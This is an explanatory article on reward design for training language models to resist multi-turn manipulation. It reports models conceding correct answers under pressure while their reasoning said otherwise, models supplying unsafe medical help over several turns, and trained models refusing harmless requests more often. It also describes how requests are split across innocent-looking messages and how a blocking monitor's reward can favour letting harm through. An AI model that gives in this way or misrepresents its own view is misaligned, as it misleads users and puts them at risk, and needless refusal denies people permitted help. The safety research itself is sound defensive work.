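# Turn-level and outcome-level rewards for training models to resist multi-turn manipulation

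## Multi-turn manipulation and training by reward

Multi-turn manipulation means getting a language model, over several exchanges, to do or say something it would have refused or denied if asked directly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read the conversation so far and write the next reply. Developers train them to decline harmful requests and answer accurately. This training mostly works in a single exchange, but it works much less well over a whole conversation, where the user can approach the same goal in stages or keep pushing.

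Developers can use reinforcement learning to make a model more resistant to manipulation. The model holds many practice conversations, and the developer scores them and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The developer can give each conversation one score based on how it ends, or score every reply separately. These two methods require different resources and teach the model different things. A "turn" here means one user message and the model's reply to it.

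### Two forms of manipulation

The first form spreads a harmful request over messages that look innocent one at a time. A harmless example is a theatre's website assistant that has been instructed not to reveal the murderer in the current play. It declines when a user asks outright. Another user asks which characters appear in the last scene, then which of those have an alibi, and so on until one name is left. Each answer alone is something the box office might tell anybody. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that models that reliably refuse a harmful request in one message still comply far too often when the user spreads it over a conversation.

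The second form is sustained pressure to abandon a correct answer, and researchers call the tendency to give in "sycophancy". *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated user believes that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weighing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly replied that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. It still held firm at turn 9 but agreed with the user at turn 12. In its written reasoning before that last reply, it called agreeing a lie and planned to include a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Among the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where the model gave in, depending on the model and the type of question.

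A distributed request may never appear in full in any one message, so the model has to piece it together. Under sustained pressure, the model can see what the user wants from the start and only has to keep giving the same reply. Many real conversations combine the two, as when a user who has been refused asks for the same thing again under another pretext.

### Why safe replies do not add up to safe conversations

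Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of giving an unsafe reply at each turn. It gets through one turn safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *T* turns with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, so the chance of at least one unsafe reply is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

With *p* = 0.02, a user has about a 33% chance of seeing the model fail at least once in a conversation of *T* = 20 turns, and about a 64% chance in one of fifty turns. A developer who tests with single prompts sees only the 2% failure rate.

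*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this calculation under a weaker condition than independence between turns. If the chance of failure is at least *p* at every turn, given no earlier failure, then the chance of some failure within *T* turns is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. Even this condition is easy to violate. For example, a model might grant a fixed 2% of harmful requests and refuse the rest, however long the user persists. Its average failure rate on a test set would be 2% at the first turn and still 2% after twenty turns. An average over many prompts therefore doesn't establish that risk compounds. Establishing that requires tracking the same request as the conversation goes on.

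The conversation so far affects how likely a model is to give in at the next turn. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the model at turn *t* receives a history *h*ₜ = (*u*₁, *a*₁, …, *u*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ), where each *u* is a user message and each *a* is one of the model's own replies, and its next reply is a random draw that depends on the whole history. If the model half-agreed at turn 3, then at turn 4 it is continuing a transcript in which the assistant has already half-agreed, and further agreement is a natural continuation. Tests on isolated prompts never reach these histories. Li and colleagues give an extreme example in which two models can score identically on a fixed set of single prompts, yet one fails at no turn of a *T*-turn conversation and the other fails at every turn, so their expected numbers of unsafe replies differ by *T*.

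Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how often models' replies stayed safe as a conversation went on. They tested three open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), using a second copy of each to play a persistent user with a fixed harmful goal. A separate classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Across the three models and two goals, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

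In Salmani and Lewis's experiments, the simulated user's messages generally became milder as the conversation went on, and after about fifteen or twenty turns the classifier rated at least about half of them safe. The assistant's replies still kept getting worse. If each reply depended only on the message just before it, the replies should have improved. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message can look safe to the classifier and still pursue the harmful goal by referring to something earlier. In that case, the history would still be affecting the replies, but through the user's earlier messages rather than the model's. The exact percentages don't deserve much weight, because the study used only two harmful prompts and no human checked the classifier, but the direction was the same in all six combinations.

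### How often 2026 models fail

Recent benchmarks give very different failure rates, in large part because they count different things as failures.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight commercial and open-weight models on 500 medical scenarios. In each scenario, the user describes a serious condition, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication. Two follow-up messages then pursue the same aim under a different framing, such as general education. A reply fails if it makes the plan easier to act on, for example by confirming a drug or supplying a dose, even if it also includes a warning. The failure rate was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third, and 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations contained at least one failure. Among conversations that opened with a fully safe reply, 61.4% contained a later failure. This rate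 was lowest for Grok 4.3, at 24.4%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 96.2%.

The researchers fixed the user's three messages in advance and sent the same ones to every model, so the user never adapted to the model's replies. The automated judge was slightly lenient. In a sample of 400 conversations, it found a failure in 66.0%, while two physicians found one in 70.5%. The compounding formula assumes that failures at the three turns are independent, which would mean about 87% of conversations contained at least one. The actual figure is lower because failures cluster in some conversations, while others have none.

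To test whether models keep a correct answer under pressure, Tang and colleagues used a simulated user that chooses each new argument based on the model's replies, for up to 25 turns. They ran 100 questions that rest on a false belief and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype. They count a failure, which they call collapse, only when the model asserts the false belief or stereotype in its own voice as a general truth, so a partial concession doesn't count.

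| Model | False beliefs, collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-belief columns include a few questions (2% to 8%, depending on the model) on which the model never stated the correct position, which is ignorance rather than giving in. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, so its own results call for some caution. Even so, a test that stopped at turn 5 would have missed a large share of the collapses for every model in the table. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the adaptive user also produced more collapses than pre-written objections did, on 50% of the false-belief questions by turn 5 compared with 20%.

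*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports lower numbers from a gentler test. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions of nine reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They followed each correct answer with eight stock challenges and recorded every switch to a wrong answer, including switches that the model later reversed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B switched at least once in 30 of the 621 conversations in which its first answer was correct, or about 5%. Claude 4.5 did so in 347 of 664, or 52%, although its accuracy averaged over all the challenges was still 86%, so a high average doesn't mean that few conversations contain a wrong answer.

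Developers run such tests on their own models before release. In its system card (a published account of a model's safety testing) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declined nearly every violating single prompt about elections. In multi-turn conversations about elections, it and other recent Claude models responded appropriately 87% to 93% of the time, with margins of error of four to six points. It can be hard to say whether a reply failed. In one case Anthropic describes, the user reframed a harmful request several times and the model kept declining, but its refusals described how one could construct the thing in question.

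OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the strictest measure. An adaptive attacker gets *n* separate attempts, each a conversation of several turns, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe assistance in any of them. The compounding formula applies across attempts, so a model with an independent 1% chance of failing each one would fail at least once in a hundred attempts about 63% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did better on this measure than the company's earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in training.

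### Safe rate and over-refusal

Most training experiments report a safe rate, the share of manipulative test conversations in which the model's final reply is safe. Another model, called a judge, usually reads the conversation and decides whether the reply is safe. The safe rate is of little use by itself, since a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program on a computer. Over-refusal is also insufficient by itself, because a model can get a perfect score by refusing nothing.

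Results from Ma and colleagues show why the safe rate should be read alongside the rate of refusing harmless requests. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to resist multi-turn manipulation. With the same instructions to the model before and after training, its average safe rate over five benchmarks rose from 66.3% to 90.4%. Its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 33.8% to 54.4% on a harder one. Whether the training was a success depends on how harmful wrongly refusing a question is compared with wrongly answering one, which the safe rate doesn't measure.

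Refusals rose even though half of the training conversations were harmless, to prevent such a rise, and the model was rewarded in those only for complying. A likely reason is that the harmless half consisted of ordinary chat, with few of the borderline questions used in over-refusal tests. Safety and helpfulness can improve together, however. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessors in both.

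### Training by reward

The terms of reinforcement learning apply fairly naturally to a conversation. The model is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible reply given the conversation so far. The *state* is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and the *action* is the model's reply. Adding that reply and the user's next message to the conversation gives the next state. In training, the user's messages usually come from another model or a script. A complete conversation produced this way is a *rollout*. Because the model draws its replies at random, the same opening message can lead to many different rollouts, and training works by comparing them.

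A *reward* is a number that says how good a reply or a rollout was. The *return* of a reply is the total reward from that point to the end of the conversation, often with later rewards counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γG*ₜ₊₁,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at turn *t* and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The definition works at other scales too. In *TRACE*, Li and colleagues apply the same recursion inside a single reply, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, so that early tokens get some credit for what follows them. The *advantage* is how much better a reply or rollout did than a baseline, such as the average of other attempts at the same conversation. When the advantage is positive, training makes the replies more probable, and when it is negative, less probable.

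Only the model's replies change in this way. The user's messages are part of the state, so they influence what the model writes, but training doesn't alter them and isn't meant to make them likelier. A developer can narrow the target further, as Ma and colleagues do by adjusting the model only on its final reply and treating everything before that, including its earlier replies, as context.

An *outcome-level reward* is a single score for the conversation, based on how it ends. In one version of Ma and colleagues' method, a judge reads the conversation, and the reward is 1 if the final reply is safe and 0 if it is not. When the user's request is harmless, the reply counts as safe only if it helps. A *turn-level reward* is a separate score for each of the model's replies.

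In a four-turn version of the argument about traffic lights, the model explains the sensors correctly at turns 1 and 2, allows at turn 3 that some lights may well work by weight, and agrees at turn 4 that they all do. An outcome-level reward gives this conversation a 0, while a turn-level reward might give the four replies 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The single 0 is correct, but it doesn't show that the first two replies were fine and that the model began to give way at the third. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result is the *credit assignment* problem, and it gets harder as conversations get longer.

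Scoring each turn separately doesn't automatically solve this. The concession at turn 3 was harmful mainly because it made the collapse at turn 4 more likely, and a judge given only turn 3 may treat it as just a polite hedge. A score based on the ending can miss earlier unsafe replies. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, 495 of the 2,521 with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one, but by then the user already had the unsafe advice. A reward based only on the final reply would give all 495 full marks, and training on every reply in them would reinforce the unsafe one too.

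## Rewarding only the end of the conversation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a standard way to train a language model when each attempt gets a single score. It compares several attempts at the same conversation and makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the higher-scoring ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train models to solve mathematical problems, and Ma and colleagues use it to train models to resist multi-turn manipulation.

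### The calculation

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The model holds *N* separate conversations from the same starting point.
2. A judge or a rule scores how each conversation ends, which gives one reward *r*ᵢ for each rollout *i*.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. This gives the advantage of each rollout: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*).
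5. It adjusts the model according to these advantages.

The adjustment in step 5 aims to maximize

(1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*L*ᵢ) Σₖ { min[*w*ᵢₖ*A*ᵢ, clip(*w*ᵢₖ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ᵢ] − *βD*ᵢₖ }.

Here *k* runs over the *L*ᵢ tokens that the model wrote in rollout *i*. The ratio *w*ᵢₖ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model sampled it, so making a token from a good rollout more probable raises the total. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. With *ε* = 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one round adds nothing more to the total. *D*ᵢₖ estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per problem and *β* = 0.04, while Ma and colleagues use 16 conversations per prompt and *β* = 0.001.

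Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show that, without the clipping and the penalty, GRPO is an old method, REINFORCE, with the group mean as its baseline (*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*). Subtracting a baseline makes the update less noisy without changing it on average. Subtracting the same constant from every reward pushes the probabilities of all possible replies down together, and because those probabilities must sum to one, the pushes cancel on average.

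The main alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the expected final reward from any point in the conversation. A good critic lets training credit each reply with how much it changed the expected reward, but the critic roughly doubles the memory and computation. The group mean in GRPO estimates the expected reward only at the start. Because of this, Mishra and colleagues prove, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end. If one good step in the middle of a rollout produced the success, training reinforces the filler around it just as strongly.

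### A four-turn example

Suppose the first three requests in a four-turn conversation are harmless and the fourth is harmful. A script supplies the user's messages, so the conversation continues no matter what the model says. The model produces four rollouts.

| Rollout | Turns 1 to 3 (harmless) | Turn 4 (harmful) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses all three | Refuses | 1 | +1 |
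| B | Answers all three | Complies | 0 | −1 |
| C | Answers all three | Complies | 0 | −1 |
| D | Answers all three | Refuses | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and each advantage is +1 or −1. (Software that uses *N* − 1 in the standard deviation gets ±0.87, which changes nothing below.)

These advantages are right for the fourth reply, but they cause problems if the developer applies them to every reply. Copying the final score unchanged to each turn gives a *broadcast reward*, which looks like a turn-level reward but contains information only about the outcome. Training then makes A's three needless refusals more likely and the good early answers in B and C less likely, while D's equally good early answers become more likely. At each of the first three turns, answering receives −1 twice and +1 once, for a total of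 −1, while refusing receives +1. On balance, this group teaches the model to refuse harmless requests.

The factor 1/*L*ᵢ adds to the problem because it gives every rollout the same total weight regardless of length, and refusals tend to be short. If A's replies total 200 tokens and B's total 2,000, each token of A's refusals counts ten times as much as each token of B's answers.

More sampling would correct the error if the model's chance of refusing at turn 4 were the same whatever it did before. A's combination of early refusals and a good ending would then be a coincidence. Other groups would contain rollouts that refuse early and comply late, and over many groups the pushes on the early turns would cancel. But a model that has already refused three times is probably more likely to refuse a fourth, since it is continuing a transcript full of refusals. If so, early refusal does raise the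 expected reward, and no amount of sampling removes the push towards it. The fault is then in the reward, which includes no penalty for refusing harmless requests. Ma and colleagues add some penalty by mixing in wholly harmless conversations.

In a longer conversation, the single score covers more replies. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes tasks of 10 to 100 turns or more, in which one wrong action at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

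### Which replies to update

A developer can avoid the errors on early turns by updating the model only on its last reply. In the example, training makes the final refusals in A and D more likely and the final compliance in B and C less likely. It does not directly affect the first three replies. Ma and colleagues chose this design because manipulation usually culminates in the final message, after a series of innocuous ones. They argue that if every turn were scored, most of the scores would come from easy turns, and the model would learn to defend itself only where that is easy.

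A developer who updates only the last reply can't directly reward early redirection. Suppose the model's reply at turn 2 steers the conversation away from where it was heading, and this makes a safe ending more likely. With a broadcast reward, rollouts containing such a reply end well more often, so the reply gets a positive advantage on average. Updating only the last reply gives the turn-2 reply no credit. The model's early behaviour may still change, because the same parameters produce all its replies and a habit learned at turn 4 can carry over to turn 2, but the training includes no check on whether that change is an improvement.

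Ma and colleagues also replay the user's messages from a script, so a good redirection cannot make the user give up or change the subject. It could help only by changing the transcript that the model continues. Teaching redirection properly would require both a simulated user that reacts to the model and training on the model's earlier replies.

The earlier replies can come from recorded conversations, which takes little compute, or the model can write them itself during training. With recordings, the model practises continuing conversations that another model produced, but in use it has to continue its own. It may never have seen a conversation in which it had partly conceded a point and needed to recover. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between training and use *covariate shift*.

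Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, tested both choices on ordinary chat with a small Llama model, using a larger one to play the user. A reward model scored only whole conversations. To train a reply in the middle of a conversation, they had the model write two alternatives at the same point, continued both to the end and compared the final scores. Since the two conversations are identical up to that point, the difference in their scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the replies. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original, for four versions with closely related update rules.

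| Source of earlier replies | Replies trained | Win rate at turn 1 | At turn 5 | Average over turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Recordings | Any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The model itself | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The model itself | Any turn | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

With 500 test conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. Training only the last reply on recordings therefore does fairly clearly worse at turn 5 than the other three methods, but the order of those three is uncertain. Updating more replies is evidently not an improvement in itself. In a second experiment, the user's questions were fixed in advance, and on one of the two datasets, training any turn from recordings had a win rate of 34%, against 70% for training only the last reply. Training any turn from the model's own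 histories reached 80%.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect recordings to do worse in longer conversations. If the trained model's replies differ from the recorded model's by at most *δ* at each turn, in a suitable measure of distance between probabilities, the gap in total reward over *H* turns is at most proportional to *δH*(*H* + 1)/2. That factor is 10*δ* for four turns and 210*δ* for twenty. The actual gap may be much smaller.

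Their experiments used GRPO with a reward only on the final turn. On a maths tutoring task, a small Gemma model's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% with training on recorded histories, and to 89.3% with training on its own histories instead. On document editing, the untrained model scored 32.2. Training on recorded histories raised the score to 33.8, but training on its own histories lowered it to 26.1. The score recovered to 34.6 only after the researchers trained the simulated user on conversations in which a much larger model had played the user. Without this training, simulated users tended to accept wrong answers. A simulated manipulator that accepts answers too easily could spoil safety training in a similar way.

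*MTSA* (2025) applies the covariate-shift argument to safety. It argues that harm accumulates over a conversation, so safety training on the last round alone will generalize poorly. This objection only partly applies to Ma and colleagues' method. Their model writes its own earlier replies during training, so it does practice responding to histories it helped produce, but it is not rewarded or penalized for those earlier replies.

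### Two rewards for the final reply

Ma and colleagues instruct the model to write three things at every turn: an assessment of what the user really wants, a decision to comply or refuse, and the reply itself. This format allows two different rewards for the last turn, *T*. With a judge, the reward is

*R* = 1 if *J*(*c*, *x*, *a*) = SAFE, and 0 otherwise,

where *c* is the conversation before the user's last message *x*, *a* is the model's reply to that message, and *J* is the judge's verdict. The alternative is a rule:

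*R* = 1 if *d* = *g* and *a* is not empty, and 0 otherwise,

where *d* is the model's stated decision and *g* is the correct one, "refuse" for a harmful conversation and "comply" for a harmless one. The rule needs no judge, because each training conversation grows out of a seed request that the developer already knows to be harmful or harmless. The condition that the reply isn't empty stops the model from collecting the reward by writing "refuse" and nothing more.

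A judge assesses what the user would receive, but judges disagree on a substantial share of individual conversations, and training on a judge's verdicts passes its mistakes on to the model. But a judge allows a third decision, in which the model steers the user towards something safe without refusing outright. The rule can't allow this because it needs a single right answer, and refusing and redirecting would both be correct in a harmful conversation.

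The rule also ignores what the reply says, so a model could write "refuse", comply anyway and score 1. Ma and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen, because the model writes its decision first and the reply follows from it. When they forced the decision "refuse" on models they had not yet trained, every reply was safe. They also had the option of training only the text up to the decision, which would make little sense if the decision didn't determine the reply.

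The known label describes the whole conversation, so the rule works only at the end. In the four-turn example, the correct decision is "refuse", so applying the rule at turns 1 to 3 would mark the model wrong for answering harmless questions.

### Groups in which every ending scores the same

If all the rewards in a group are equal, each equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula for the advantage divides zero by zero. Standard practice is to set the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) shows that only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy can then change the model. If all four rollouts refuse the harmful request, they all get an advantage of zero, even though one of them also refused three harmless requests.

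Such groups are common. If each rollout has an independent chance *p* of ending safely, the chance that all *N* get the same score is

*p*^*N* + (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For *p* = 0.9 this is about 66% with four rollouts and 19% with sixteen. For *p* = 0.99 it is 96% and 85%. Ma and colleagues sample sixteen rollouts per prompt for this reason.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, show that putting the average success rate into this formula underestimates the share of groups with identical scores, because the model nearly always solves some prompts and nearly always fails others. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics in groups of four. If the model had a 25% chance of solving each problem, about 32% of groups would have identical scores. In a log of 800 groups from one training run, 69% did, and in most of those every answer was wrong.

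The effect on learning was large. Accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4% with the group mean as the baseline. It reached 73.8% when the researchers gave every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Doubling the group size removed most of the difference, raising accuracy to 81.7% with the group mean and 85.8% with the fixed values. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other remedies, such as sampling again until a group contains both successes and failures, or predicting which prompts the model will learn nothing from and skipping them.

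In safety training, if a manipulation succeeds every time, every attempt in the group gets a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the conversations it handles worst. Fixed advantages would give a signal in these cases, but would only push the model away from its unsafe replies, since the group contains no safe one to move towards. Nie and colleagues tested fixed advantages on mathematics, so their effect on safety and over-refusal is an open question.

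As training succeeds, more groups have a reward of 1 for every rollout. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the overall learning signal is strongest when half of a group succeeds. Each rare failure still has a large effect, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. If one rollout in a group of sixteen fails, its advantage is −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26.

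### Noise from routine turns

Even when the scores in a group differ, many of the replies that share them may not have affected the result. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a turn *routine* if the distribution of final rewards is the same whichever reply the model gives, and *critical* otherwise. The *decision density* *ρ* is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns. If the model's replies in the first three turns of the example don't affect the fourth, *ρ* is 1/4.

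When every turn shares one advantage for the whole conversation, training reinforces a routine reply if the conversation happens to end well and discourages it if the conversation happens to end badly. These effects cancel on average but not exactly in any finite sample, so each routine turn adds noise to the update without adding signal. Pernot and Retault call this *signal dilution*. A perfect critic would give every routine reply an advantage of zero.

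To measure the disadvantage of conversation-level training, they compare signal-to-noise ratios, the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation. If the number of critical turns stays fixed while routine turns accumulate, the average update stays about the same size under both methods. But the variance of the conversation-level update grows in proportion to the number of turns, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of that number. The advantage of turn-level training, measured as the ratio of the two signal-to-noise ratios, therefore grows in proportion to 1/√*ρ*, doubling when the density of critical turns falls from 1 to 1/4.

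Besides a perfect critic, this result assumes that routine turns have exactly no effect on the outcome, that the model keeps varying its replies on them, and that the rollouts in a group do not all score the same. Real training will usually not meet these conditions, and Pernot and Retault treat the formula as an upper limit on the benefit of turn-level training. If the critic's errors add noise of variance *σ*², the benefit is proportional to 1/√(*ρ* + *σ*²), so once *σ*² exceeds the decision density *ρ*, adding more routine turns barely increases the benefit.

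They tested the theory in an artificial game in which a small model passes through a series of doors. Some doors decide the outcome, and a chosen number of irrelevant choices lie between them. With fifty irrelevant choices for every decisive one (*ρ* = 1/51), the signal-to-noise ratio of turn-level training was 17.41 times that of conversation-level training. With no irrelevant choices, the ratio was still 2.30 times as high, because a perfect critic also removes other noise. The fitted exponent was −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5.

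Turn-level training saved much less than those ratios suggest. At *ρ* = 1/51, conversation-level training took about 2.1 times as many steps to reach the target score, and at *ρ* = 1 the two methods took about the same number. The factor of 2.1 overstates the advantage of turn-level training, because the step count leaves out the extra rollouts used to estimate the value of each position. Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on real language-model agents, and nobody has measured the decision density of such agents.

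For manipulation, the density of critical turns probably depends on the kind of conversation. When a user presses the model to abandon a correct answer, a partial concession at one turn makes the next easier, so most turns are likely to be critical and dilution should be mild even in a long exchange. When a user spreads a harmful request over innocent-looking messages, many early replies may be close to routine, especially if the user follows a script. Updating only the last reply removes the noise from these early replies without adding overhead, but it also prevents the model from learning from any early reply that did matter.

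## Rewarding each reply

Researchers use the term "turn-level reward" for four kinds of number: a copy of the final score, a judge's rating of each reply, a label marking the decisive turn, and an estimate of how the conversation would continue. These differ in how much information they add beyond the conversation's outcome.

### A copy of the final score

Broadcasting a rollout's reward to each of its turns adds no information. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a common version for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a search engine. After copying the reward, the training program calculates the mean and standard deviation over turns instead of rollouts. This changes only how much each rollout counts, so a rollout of ten turns counts ten times in the mean. In the four-rollout example, every rollout has four turns, so the advantages are still +1 and −1.

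Like the good early answers in B and C, a correct tool call gets a negative advantage if the rollout later fails. In a group with both successes and failures, the total credit for tool calls is negative exactly when the failed rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the successful ones, even if most rollouts succeeded. Failed rollouts often contain more, partly because models tend to try again after a call fails. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics this way, its accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a reference without tools.

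The opposite error, reinforcing bad actions, occurs in successful attempts. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They compared its actions with a map of valid steps built from successful attempts. By this standard, 41.6% of the actions in the model's successful attempts were unreasonable, and training reinforced them all.

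Such actions can do harm just by staying in the transcript. In one task, Ding and colleagues had the model continue 50 times from the same point in the simulated house, and 50 more times with the house unchanged but four unreasonable actions added to the history. The success rate fell from 82% to 58%. This was a single task, but a partial concession to a manipulative user could do harm in the same way.

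### A judge's verdict on each reply

A judge can also score whether each reply was acceptable, given what came before it. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-OSS-120B to score each turn of an agent that searches Wikipedia, and a simple rule to check the agent's final answer. In the four-rollout example, such a judge could mark down A's three needless refusals, which don't affect the final score.

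The meaning of the verdict depends on what the judge reads. If it reads only the conversation up to the reply, it scores the reply as it looked at the time. A judge can also have hindsight. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with others, including CriticSearch, in which the judge reads the finished attempt and the correct answer before marking each action. Hindsight makes it easier to find the concession that led to a collapse, but it could also lead a judge to condemn an answer that was fine to give anyone, only because this user later misused it.

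Either way, the verdict is an opinion about the reply, not a measurement of its effect on how the conversation ends. Zhang therefore classifies judges and process reward models (models trained to score intermediate steps) as proxies for this effect, unless someone has checked their scores against what happens when the conversation continues.

### A score relative to the decisive turn

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) train TurnGate, a monitor that reads each of an assistant's replies before the user sees it and either passes or blocks it. The reward depends on the decisive turn *t*\*, the first turn at which delivering the reply would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful aim. For a harmless conversation, *t*\* is infinite. Two conversations with identical user messages can have different decisive turns, because a detailed answer may give the user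 enough information when a general one would not.

The reward at turn *t* has five cases, where *P*, *H*, *E*, *M* and *F* are positive weights that the developer chooses.

| Case | What the monitor does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pass | Passes a reply before *t*\*, or any reply in a harmless conversation | +*P* |
| Exact block | Blocks at *t*\* | +*H* |
| Early block | Blocks before *t*\* in a harmful conversation | −*E*(1 − *φ*) |
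| Missed block | Passes the reply at *t*\* | −*M* |
| False alarm | Blocks in a harmless conversation | −*F* |

The number *φ* lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the penalty for blocks that come only slightly too early. Shen and colleagues consider *φ* = 0, *φ* = *t*/*t*\*, and *φ* = (*t*/*t*\*)². The first applies the full penalty however close the block is to the right turn. With the second and *t*\* = 4, the penalty is a quarter of *E* for blocking at turn 3 and three quarters of *E* for blocking at turn 1.

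This reward also accounts for when in the conversation the harm occurs. A single label for the whole conversation can't distinguish a timely block from a premature one, and a judge who looks for replies that are harmful on their own may find none.

The weights need to be chosen carefully because the rewards for correct passes add up. Suppose all five weights are 1, *φ* = *t*/*t*\*, *t*\* = 4, and a block ends the conversation, as it does in TurnGate's training. Blocking at the right turn earns rewards for three correct passes and a hit, for a total of 4. Missing the decisive turn earns 3 − 1 = 2, and blocking one turn early earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. A monitor that isn't sure of the timing therefore does slightly better by letting the harmful reply through than by blocking one turn early. Raising *M* above 1.25 reverses this. To make a miss worse than a block at the first turn, *M* would have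 to exceed 3.75.

The same reward could in principle train the assistant itself, with refusing in place of blocking. But TurnGate learns from stored conversations, where the decisive turn is fixed. An assistant in training writes new replies in every rollout. The decisive turn depends on those replies, so someone would have to identify it again each time.

### An estimate of how the conversation would continue

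The value of a point in a conversation is the average final score if the model carries on from there. A developer can estimate it by letting the model finish the conversation several times from that point. If the value is higher after a reply than before it, the reply helped. The judge scores only the endings, but comparing the values shows what difference one reply made, which a single ending can't show.

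*MTSA* applies this idea to safety, comparing two replies at the same point as Gao and colleagues did for ordinary chat.

1. A second model plays a manipulative user, and the two models talk for up to five turns.
2. At some turn, with history *s*, the training program takes the model's reply *a* and obtains an alternative *a*′. In the first round of training, when many replies are still harmful, the alternative comes from rewriting a harmful reply under a safety instruction. Later, the model samples its own alternatives.
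3. The models play both versions of the conversation to the end.
4. A reward model that weighs safety against helpfulness scores the two endings, *R* and *R*′.
5. Training adjusts the model to minimize

{ (1/*η*) [ log(*π*(*a*|*s*)/*π*₀(*a*|*s*)) − log(*π*(*a*′|*s*)/*π*₀(*a*′|*s*)) ] − (*R* − *R*′) }².

Here *π* is the model being trained, *π*₀ is the model before this round, and *η* sets the size of the step. The square brackets contain how far training has shifted the model's preference from *a*′ towards *a*. The loss is zero when this shift equals *η*(*R* − *R*′). With *η* = 1 and *R* − *R*′ = 0.5, *a* should become about 1.65 times as likely relative to *a*′ as it was before. If the endings score the same, the preference should not change.

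A reply at turn 2 that steers the conversation somewhere safer can therefore earn credit at turn 2. This is impossible in the method of Ma and colleagues, where training updates only the last reply. *MTSA* uses sampled endings instead of a critic because critics often predict poorly in multi-turn conversations.

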